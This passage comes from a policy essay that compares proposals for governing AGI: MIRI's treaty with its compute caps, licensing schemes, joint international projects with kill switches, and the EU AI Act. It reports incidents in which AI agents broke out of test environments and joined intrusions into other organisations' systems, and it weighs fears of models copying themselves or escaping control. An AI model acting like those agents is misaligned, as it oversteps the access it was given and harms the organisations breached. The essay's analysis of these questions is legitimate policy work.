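The training limits are in Articles II and IV. Developers may do training runs below 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. From there up to 10²⁴ FLOP they need approval and accept monitoring, and above 10²⁴ the agreement bans new training runs. Post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, has a lower ceiling of 10²³, and any additional training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training. Some examples, using the 6 × N × D estimate of training compute, are:

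| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| New model, 1 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ | Free |
| New model, 10 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² | Monitored |
| New model, 100 billion weights, 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Existing 100-billion-weight model, 400 billion more tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ | Banned |

A university laboratory could do the free run in under a day on 16 H100 chips running at half their 16-bit peak speed, and it could keep those chips on its own premises.

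The monitored run would take the same chips about three months. Before starting, the developer must hand over its training code, give officials supervised access to its data and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors must be at the site and approve the run in writing, so a small company in Canada would need a Chinese inspector's approval. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and the Technical Body can demand copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model's abilities look worrying.

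Training the banned new model would take six times the computation the limit allows, or about 24 years on those 16 chips. The model is not large by the standards of 2025, when DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The Technical Body could allow training above the limit for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, unless either council member objected.

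The last row covers a gap in the main limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many had open weights. A treaty cannot recall those weights, but it can forbid anyone to improve the models much. People could go on using existing models, including existing versions of ChatGPT.

### Chips and research

A training limit is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the computers are. Article V gives members 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to bring it into a declared facility. Members then submit a register of locations and serial numbers, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chip. Broken chips count as working until officials certify their destruction. Owners keep their property, and large data centres can stay where they are, but owners of small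 clusters may have to move their chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely.

Article VI extends the tracking back to the factories. A plant that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips, and the council may cap world production so that no state can stockpile chips and then leave the treaty. Under Article VII, inspectors check what declared chips are used for, and chips whose use they cannot verify must be switched off. This check is a weak point because benign and dangerous uses are hard to tell apart, as Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*.

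Article VIII restricts four kinds of research: better or cheaper ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, advances in making AI chips, and designs for more powerful or efficient chips. The Technical Body decides which projects may continue under supervision and which are banned. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, remains legal. Under Article IX, each member sets up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers and punishes violations, while the United States and China interview people who used to work in restricted fields and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. That is few enough to track, but the estimate excludes anyone who learns the field later.

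### States outside the agreement, and enforcement

Treaty members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but would refuse almost all sales of chips and chip-making machines to non-members, who could also face sanctions. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts that some states might go ahead anyway and concludes that the ban needs strict enforcement.

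A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can demand an explanation under Article XI. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The council may then order more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. Article X protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum.

If these measures fail, or there is no time for them, Article XII allows any member to sabotage an AI project electronically, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, in member and non-member states alike. The attacking state must publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. It may not annex territory, and other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews each attack afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues argue that states would use force against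 such a threat anyway, and that explicit rules make deterrence clearer and abuse harder. However, a nuclear-armed state that has never signed the agreement has not promised to refrain from retaliating, and an attack on its data centres could start a war.

Article XIII lets the Technical Body test models trained within the limits to see whether the limits are still low enough. Article XIV leaves amendments to the council and requires a review conference every three years. Article XV lets a state withdraw with 12 months' notice, during which it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. The United States would have no AI industry by the time it left, which makes the right to withdraw close to nominal.

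Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the whole text soon. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, describes a gradual route. The two powers would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin tracking chips within their own borders. They would then warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits. Scher and colleagues say the political will for such limits does not exist.

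### From a compute cap to a campaign for prohibition

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed the threshold that MIRI uses as its main limit, 10²⁴ FLOP. It would have banned AI systems above that threshold and regulated those above 10²¹ FLOP with measures such as security requirements and outside audits. The two limits differ in scope. Miotti's treaty forbids possession and use as well as development, so its members would have had to switch off GPT-4, which took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It also explicitly bans AGI, regardless of compute.

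MIRI's version, written two years after the 2023 text, differs from it in other ways too. The 2023 text defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers do most AI training at lower precision, so a lawyer reading it literally could argue that much of a training run did not count. MIRI's version counts 16-bit equivalents or the total number of operations in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. The 2023 treaty would also have come into force 60 days after two states ratified it, even if neither had an AI industry. It requires members to report their own hardware, practise stopping a dangerous training run, and negotiate an inspection agency later, whereas MIRI's version has inspectors in place from the start.

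Andrea Miotti now runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, and his emphasis has moved from numbers to prohibition. His fullest recent case for a ban is *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay published in the magazine Persuasion on 24 June 2026.

The essay describes superintelligence as the ultimate principal-agent problem, economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests rather than their own. Under its proposal, the United States would ban the development of superintelligence at home and build an international agreement on the principle of "trust but verify". Members would put pressure on outsiders through export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. The essay sets no compute threshold and does not mention air strikes, which makes its proposal easier to support than MIRI's but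 harder to apply, since a company could not tell which of its planned training runs to cancel.

Two of the essay's arguments are weaker than they sound. Miotti quotes the head of the National Security Agency as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. That is alarming, but it is evidence of what a system can hack under human direction, and Miotti's main fear is of systems that nobody directs. He also notes that no one has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But he argues that building a superintelligence is itself the catastrophe, so the comparison should be with the spread of nuclear weapons to new states, which the nuclear treaty slowed but did not stop.

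ControlAI has used each new incident to call for urgent action. In August, Bilge's *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (2026) cited OpenAI's announcement that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability in one of its models, and a Financial Times report that the company had dismantled the team that makes such judgements. A month later, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

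Legislators in the United States and Britain have begun to respond with bills, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 British MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support the bill proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, and that the government answered that a ban was not the right approach. In the United States, Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that Senator Sanders's bill would forbid. If that is right, the bill's definition, which is based on abilities, may cover products that people use every day. Miotti's essay has the opposite fault, because its definition, based on compute, is easy to apply but only loosely related to danger.

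### Research limits and free inquiry

Under Article VIII, members must not assist banned research by funding, teaching or publishing it, so a lecturer who explains a cheaper way to train models could break the law. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that it is necessary here to keep the compute limits effective. They cite as precedents the American "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons information, the secrecy orders that the government can place on patents, and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily ruled out certain experiments on DNA.

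Governments and scientists have restricted research before, but these precedents don't establish that restrictions would work for AI. The Asilomar rules were voluntary. American courts never settled whether the "born secret" doctrine is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against The Progressive, a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb. The United States treated encryption as a munition until 1996, and by then strong encryption software was circulating worldwide. AI know-how has already spread in much the same way.

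The restriction could also hinder the research that the halt is meant to make time for. Methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also tend to make it more useful, and an official could reasonably class them as improvements in training. The Technical Body can allow such work under supervision, so a lot would depend on how its officials judged individual projects.

### A fixed limit and better algorithms

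MIRI's thresholds date from mid-2025. If algorithms have kept improving about threefold a year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP sixteen months later achieves roughly what took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the thresholds were set, which is about the compute of DeepSeek-R1. That model was not dangerous in the sense MIRI has in mind, so the limit has not failed, but it has lost a good part of its safety margin.

The 2023 treaty deals with this through a yearly conference that can lower the threshold. MIRI's agreement allows faster changes. The head of the Technical Body can change a limit immediately for 30 days, and the council then decides whether to keep the change. But lowering the limit only helps for a while. To restrict training as tightly as before, the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster would have to fall at the same rate, from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and less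 than one after three. Inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary computers, which is why the agreement relies on the research ban. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. The transformer architecture behind today's language models, for example, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold.

Existing models may now be a bigger gap. The agreement lets people keep running them, on the assumption, reasonable in August 2025, that they could not do much to advance AI research by themselves. Scher and colleagues wrote that once AI could substantially automate AI development, a treaty would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. If METR is right that the July 2026 models may have crossed an early-warning threshold for such automation, the agreement needs stricter rules than those MIRI published.

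### When the halt would end

The agreement has unlimited duration, and its articles set no condition for ending the halt. In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions: a field of alignment research with a record of success over years, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and theft, and a single cautious development project under global monitoring. Leaders might also want answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Miotti did put a condition in the 2023 treaty, which lets the international agency lift the limit once it has "compelling evidence" that it can build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Neither text specifies what evidence would be enough or how many experts make a consensus.

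Scher and colleagues reply that the details are open to debate, and that leaders can end a long halt early if they decide a shorter one is enough. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk a good deal but might also end before the problem is solved. That is a fair answer about length, but it doesn't settle who decides when the halt ends. Because the United States and China each have a veto, either could prolong the halt after the other was satisfied, perhaps only because it expected to lose the race that followed. The halt could also end for the wrong reason, if leaders who suspected a secret project abroad abandoned the agreement and built superintelligence themselves. Scher and colleagues expect some leaders to face that choice.

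METR's October review suggests how hard an honest test would be. Anthropic's internal report did not persuade Jurkovic and colleagues that anyone could confidently rule out misalignment, even though it described models of limited ability that Anthropic had built itself. To end the halt, examiners would need that confidence about a system more capable than they are, before anyone had built it.

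## The view that AGI should be built only under international licence or by a joint project

Some people share the fears of those who want to halt AGI development but would let it continue, only if several states control it together. Their two main proposals are international licensing, in which companies keep building under permits and inspections that states agree on, and a joint project that the states run themselves.

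### Why share control

Bengio argued for shared control in 2024, citing four dangers. Hostile states or terrorists could use AGI for mass destruction. AI could manipulate voters on a large scale. Whoever controls the first superintelligence could stop everyone else from getting one and then rule unchecked. The system could also escape human control. Bengio argues that governments have to reduce these dangers together, because a remedy for one can make another worse. Racing to build AGI before an adversary does may help prevent its hostile use, but it leaves less time to learn how to control the system and gives the winner great power.

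This is an argument against leaving AGI to companies or to one government. Bengio takes seriously the possibility of a self-coup, in which a leader already in office uses superintelligence to stay there. He suggests moving most frontier work into public-private partnerships under government security, with treaties and multilateral bodies to check the governments. His example is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which states created by treaty. He calls it non-governmental, which is not quite right. Delegates from its member states govern it, though no single state controls it. A network of such laboratories in different countries, all non-profit, would spread power further. Bengio is also one of the 29 people who wrote *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025).

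Bengio thinks an AGI treaty can work only if states first develop a way to check compliance, and in 2024 he knew of no reliable one. He also thought AGI might be a few years away and the new institutions could take years to negotiate. If he is right, AGI may well arrive before the institutions do. He doesn't say in his paper that companies should stop and wait.

### An agency that licenses developers

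In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a two-layer licensing scheme. National regulators approve and inspect companies, and an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, checks the regulators. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, a state without a certified regulator could not import advanced AI chips.

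Companies would keep their weights and profits, but they would have to tell the government how they protect the weights, and the required protection would get stricter as models become more capable. At SL4 and SL5, they may need help from their country's intelligence agencies. The international agency would also promote research and wider access to AI, which would give countries without AI companies a reason to join.

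Belfield relies on chips because few firms make them. He writes that each item of sensitive nuclear equipment on the exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. He admits that the scheme would make less sense if developers could spread training across many sites or if algorithms improved significantly. Algorithms have been improving significantly all along.

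In *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*, Jerome Glenn argues that the regulation of AGI should start at the United Nations. Glenn heads the Millennium Project, a think tank, and chairs a panel on AGI for the UN's Council of Presidents of the General Assembly. He wants a framework convention, a treaty in which states agree on general aims first and add detailed protocols later. It would set red lines on development and sort AGI work into tiers of risk, with standards and licences for some and joint research facilities for the riskiest. Governments would run national licensing systems, and an international system would certify that an AGI is secure, honest and under control. Glenn stops short of calling for a UN agency and asks instead for a quick study of whether one is feasible.

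States signed the best-known framework convention, the one on climate change, in 1992. They agreed the first binding targets in 1997, and these came into force in 2005. Glenn cites global warming as a danger the world has known about for decades and still has no system to reverse, and concludes that work on AGI should start at once. Certification may be even harder than acting quickly, given how little METR's reviewers could confidently rule out at Anthropic.

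International lawyers took up the subject in the autumn of 2026. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that warnings from the heads of AI companies should prompt urgent work on international regulation. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that states can constrain both the development and the deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Any licensing scheme depends on this claim. If it holds only for deployment, a licence can control what a company sells but not what it builds. The idea also has some official support. In July 2025, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a site on international law, China became the first major power to formally propose an international AI institution.

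### A joint project

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, argue that inspecting finished models is too late, because a model may become dangerous during training. They want constant oversight by people who can abort a training run, and conclude that this requires a single facility and a ban on all others. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the satellite consortium that a group of states founded in 1964. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes a Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, in which an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would gather most of the advanced chips at a few sites and member states would keep the means to switch them off.

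| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | IOCCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may build | MAGIC alone, above about 10²⁴ FLOP | The project's contractors; anyone else needs its approval above 10²⁷ FLOP | Supervised sites only, above a threshold that falls as algorithms improve |
| Who checks | Members verify each other's bans; cloud companies block large runs | The project oversees any outside run that it approves | The IOCCR monitors all use of advanced AI; states monitor the IOCCR |
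| Who holds the weights | MAGIC, on systems cut off from the internet | Nine founding states, each with an encrypted part | The IOCCR |
| Who benefits | All signatories, equitably | Investors by shareholding, with 10% reserved for countries that obey the limits | Members, through computing quotas that reflect population and need |

MAGIC is the strictest of the three. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes it, would require it to meet national-security standards, including closed facilities and clearances. MAGIC therefore makes both tight security and an international regime prerequisites for AGI. Hausenloy and colleagues would put it in a neutral country such as Singapore, compartmentalise scientists' work, threaten leakers with prison and bar staff from taking similar jobs afterwards. As evidence that this can work, they note that the American military kept the nature of the Manhattan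 Project secret even though 130,000 people worked on it. The public didn't know, but Soviet intelligence found out.

MAGIC would begin with models of about GPT-4's ability and try to match them with designs that its scientists can prove safe. It would then slowly build more capable models, pausing whenever it lacked a proof of safety. Nobody has such a proof for a general-purpose model, so in practice MAGIC might amount to an agreement to halt development, with a joint laboratory working on safe designs. It would resemble the single cautious project that might follow the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues.

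Forethought's plan is less strict and much more specific. Its nine founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan is not a founder because including it might keep China from joining later. The United States holds 52% of the shares and the other founders hold 15% between them. Another 10% is for countries that obey the training limit and don't attack members, and the remaining 23% is for sale. Votes are proportional to shares, and most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions, such as choosing a contractor or deploying a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

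This check on American power would weaken if companies and individuals bought shares, because they cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, which is a two-thirds majority by itself. The founders' rule would still restrain it, but the draft treaty at the end of Forethought's proposal omits that rule.

Forethought adds two physical checks. Every founder's leadership has access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be on American soil. And nobody can decrypt the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agree, if engineers can make that work. For a stored copy they can, with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. They encrypt the weights with a key k and choose a random curve

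f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

in modular arithmetic. Each founder gets one point on the curve, other than the point at x = 0. Any six points determine the curve and so reveal k, while five leave every possible key equally likely. But a model must be decrypted to run, so whoever guards a data centre could still try to copy the weights from the chips.

The IOCCR plan depends less on voting rules. The organisation punishes violations by cutting off access to its models and then to computing power. Separately, a minority of member states, perhaps 30%, can switch off chips remotely. As a last resort, a state acting alone could bomb a data centre, and the plan puts the sites far from cities with this in mind. This gives states a check on the organisation if someone captures it, but it also requires them to deliberately leave the world's most valuable buildings open to attack.

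### Is one project safer than several?

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a single project would end the race, at least among its members, and could set one balance between speed and safety for all of them. Forethought thinks being able to pause, even for a few months at a time, could be hugely valuable. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds that an international monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than other regimes, though it might reduce national sovereignty, and concludes that it is too soon to tell which regime is most feasible.

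A monopoly on AGI development might reduce the risk of theft. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies each face a 10% chance per year that spies will steal a frontier model. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A single project with the same 10% risk would be about four times safer. Every intelligence service would concentrate on it because it would hold the only AGI in the world, but its risk would have to rise to 41% to cancel the gain.

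The same arithmetic favours having several developers when the danger is a mistake. If five separate teams each have a 50% chance of noticing a flaw in a training method, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, compared with 50% for a single team. Real companies use similar methods and would often miss the same flaws, so the real advantage is smaller. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and they suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though this would be harder to secure.

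Another remedy is to put critics inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, lists ways to do this. She discusses a project run by the American government alone, and takes no position on whether it would be a good idea, but most of her suggestions would also suit a multinational project. A board of technical experts would have legal power to refuse a new training run. Separate teams would estimate and manage the risk of catastrophe. Staff who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously, in a process that has to reach a resolution. This is better than having no critics, but all of them would work for the project.

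### What European law already requires

No international agency licenses frontier models today. The nearest thing in force is the European Union's AI Act, which covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

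Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act does not require developers to get a licence or other approval before they train or release a model.

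A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 defines adequate security. Developers that sign it must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders (roughly SL3) and any others they expect. For unreleased weights, the code calls for a register of every device and location that holds a copy, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, encryption in storage and in transit, and limits on who may enter the data centre. Developers may use other measures that achieve the same aims. The register, like nuclear-style accounts, will not include stolen copies.

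The Act may not cover the months before release, when the weights already exist, because it excludes research, testing and development on a model before the model goes on the market. According to a report in The Next Web in October 2026, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers such tests. The text partly supports them, but it also directs developers to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale, and it excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. An agent loose in another company's network is arguably in real-world conditions, even if nobody meant it to be. The exemption is also harder to invoke for a model that is already on sale. Bloomberg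 reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month, which may settle whether the exemption applies.

The United States has so far preferred voluntary rules. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) describes the document that the White House and leading companies released in October as a path towards self-regulation.

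### One model under both designs

Suppose a South Korean company wants to train a model using 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take a million H100 chips about ten weeks at half their peak speed.

Under a licensing scheme like Belfield's, the company first notifies the Korean regulator and submits a safety case, a structured argument that the training run will be acceptably safe, similar to what nuclear power plant operators have to submit. The case covers the abilities the company expects the model to have, the company's security and its plans for testing. Independent assessors comment on it, and the regulator may refuse permission. If the regulator demands SL5, the application stalls, probably for years, because nobody has built an SL5 data centre. If it accepts a lower level, training begins, and auditors check the data centre's reports to make sure no other large run is hidden among the declared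 work.

Independent testers then examine the finished model. The regulator can authorise its release or require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. The company keeps the weights and sells access. The international agency judges Korea's regulator and need not rule on the model itself. If the regulator approved a dangerous model, the agency could withdraw its certification and Korea would lose its chip imports. By then the model would already exist, and the punishment would be awkward to impose, since Korean firms make much of the memory that AI chips depend on.

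Under Forethought's joint project, the company cannot train the model for itself without the project's approval. It can bid to be the project's contractor, and choosing one is a major decision. If it wins, the project pays for the run and owns the result. Hastings-Woodhouse's rules would also require a report to the board each time the training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, grew by a set factor. In 2025, OpenAI's factor was two and Google DeepMind's was six. A run ten times larger than the last would trigger three reports with OpenAI's factor and one with Google DeepMind's. The board would also want a new safety case before each stage of development.

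When training ends, the founders divide the key to the model's weights among themselves. Deploying the model requires another major decision, after which countries in good standing can buy restricted access. The company receives what its contract provides, plus a share of the profits if it has bought shares. Under MAGIC, the model might never be released outside the facility, but members would receive its scientific results, such as a new cancer treatment, after checks that the results posed no danger.

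Under the AI Act as it stands, the same company would notify the Commission and, if it had signed the code of practice, send in a safety report before release. It could then go ahead without waiting for an answer.

### Delay, capture and unequal access

Shared control is slow, and Forethought accepts that an international project would be more bureaucratic than an American one and might fall behind competitors. The designs partly address this by making it easier to stop work than to continue it. A minority of states can halt work under the IOCCR, and Hastings-Woodhouse would let technical staff trigger an emergency pause. For warnings, she points to CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

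Permission to build would still be slow. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which discusses American tests, suggests that decisions to block a model should be time-bound and as reversible as possible. A deadline helps only if the agency has enough staff to meet it. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the test OpenAI proposed in June 2026 could not block a release and would lapse at its deadline. If a model can be released once the deadline passes, an overworked agency in effect approves every model it has not finished testing. Blocking models until the agency decides protects the public, but it gives companies and states outside the regime time to catch up.

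Each design is open to a different form of capture. A national regulator may go easy on its country's leading company, and the international agency sees mainly what the regulator shows it. In a joint project, the danger is that one member takes over, as the United States could under Forethought's draft treaty, or that the project becomes more powerful than the states meant to control it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns of the second danger. The IOCCR's off-switch is the strongest safeguard against both, but it makes a new kind of blackmail possible. If every state counted equally, 57 out of 190 could threaten to shut down the world's advanced AI unless their demands were met.

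Access would be unequal even if nobody cheated. Forethought admits that its list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any international control. The reserved 10% of shares is meant to compensate, with half divided equally among countries and half by population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, India, as a non-member in good standing, would get about $9 billion, or $6 per person. The United States would get $520 billion, or about $1,500 per person, although it would also have put up most of the founders' money. The MAGIC and IOCCR proposals are meant to distribute shares more fairly, but Hausenloy and colleagues concede that opening the research to every member would make it harder to secure. They would have many states join the ban but admit only a few to the laboratory.

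Supporters can reply that access already depends on one government's decisions. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the American government's action against Anthropic's models in June made them unavailable worldwide for 18 days. Users in other countries had no vote on that. Under Forethought's rules, four of the other founders could have blocked a deployment decision, but a shutdown that counted as routine would still have needed only American votes.

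## The view that neither condition should be imposed

Some people would let developers build AGI without first reaching weapons-grade security or waiting for an international regime. Their reasons differ, and someone who thinks the nuclear comparison is silly may have no opinion about China. Several of their arguments also count against only one of the conditions, so someone who distrusts government secrecy may still want a treaty.

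### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case against treating AI like a weapon. They class AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but slowly, because businesses had to reorganise around them. In World Bank conference slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

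Slow adoption doesn't protect against criminals, who can use a new model on the day they get it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's, because the harm lies in how the thief combines many innocent steps. They therefore think the best protection against misuse is further downstream, in spam filters, browser warnings and checks on who buys dangerous biological materials. They call this approach resilience, and it works whether or not attackers use AI.

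They contrast it with nonproliferation, meaning any policy that limits who can get powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models. Because the know-how is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, such a policy has to become more intrusive every year to achieve the same result. It also leaves society dependent on a few models, so one flaw exposes everyone, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If the weights leak anyway, a society that relied on containment has little else to protect it.

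Narayanan and Kapoor think the right comparison for accidents is nuclear power, which never had an arms race because a country that neglects safety mostly harms itself. But they explicitly exclude military AI from their essay, which is a large gap here because Aschenbrenner and Arnold want developers to secure their weights mainly because of what a rival's armed forces could do with them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk whose true probability may be zero. They hope research can settle the question, as further measurements did for the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Until then, they say, governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But the decisive observation about a superintelligence might require building one, which could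 cause the catastrophe, while measuring an asteroid can't make it hit the Earth.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but not their argument about safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he argued that AI develops dangerous abilities that surprise even its developers, which justifies extraordinary regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy, a permanent inspectorate and even military confrontation, and were enforceable only because enriched uranium is so hard to get. They see no equivalent bottleneck in AI. Treaty drafters would name advanced chips as the bottleneck, but better algorithms weaken that limit every year.

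Kapoor and Narayanan also point to encryption. Besides its export controls, the American government proposed back doors in encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It eventually backed down, and encryption made online banking possible. This is a fair warning about overreach, but encryption mostly protects its users, whereas a model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. Their better precedent is the fuzzer, a program that finds flaws by bombarding software with random inputs. Fuzzers have long outperformed people at this, and anyone can download one, yet they became standard tools for defenders.

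### The argument after the break-ins of 2026

The 2025 essay relied heavily on how organisations adopt technology. An AI would have to do well at minor decisions before anyone trusted it with important ones, and a system that took orders too literally would fail and be redesigned. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, and METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Careful adoption offered no protection because the harm happened during the testing meant to prevent it, before anyone had trusted the agents with anything. This supports strictly isolating models during development, as RAND's higher security levels require.

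The aftermath fits the normal-technology view better. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes ordinary repairs. The company replaced the affected credentials, tightened access to its computing clusters and improved its alerts so that a serious warning reaches somebody within minutes. Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), written for the news site CyberScoop, reports that several security experts thought the public reaction excessive. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne complained that people were using cybersecurity as an excuse for arguments about doom. Matt Hartman, a former official at the American cybersecurity agency CISA, said companies can monitor agents, limit their permissions and detect odd behaviour, with some loss of speed and capability. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security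 Centre, dismissed a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of agents might take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, objecting that Amodei hadn't explained how the swarm would persist or escape the police.

Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, went further and said there was "zero chance" of Anthropic's best models copying themselves into the wild, because they need supercomputers that exist only in data centres. This is too strong, because cloud companies rent out servers that can hold a large model. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each and fit in the memory of two servers with eight H100 chips each. Newer models may well need more memory, and Tait is right that a model couldn't spread across ordinary home computers. But states have data centres, so his point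 shouldn't reassure people who worry about theft by states.

By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expected AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and took seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They now put more weight on the limits to what society can absorb, and on a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has advanced fast, and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results, which is some evidence against an imminent explosion in AI research, though a better model could change that. The gap is less reassuring about misuse, because attackers can easily check whether a hack has worked, and AI is improving fastest at tasks of that kind.

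Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. They concede that restricting access to advanced models might help for a short time, and that the American government has done little to build resilience, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. Their alternative has therefore largely not been put into practice, and it depends on thousands of organisations patching their systems rather than on a handful of developers, as containment does.

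The argument counts against both conditions because both would restrict who can have powerful AI. It is much weaker against good security itself. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the theft of a model as a shock to prepare for, and their argument is consistent with developers making theft difficult.

### Does secrecy concentrate power?

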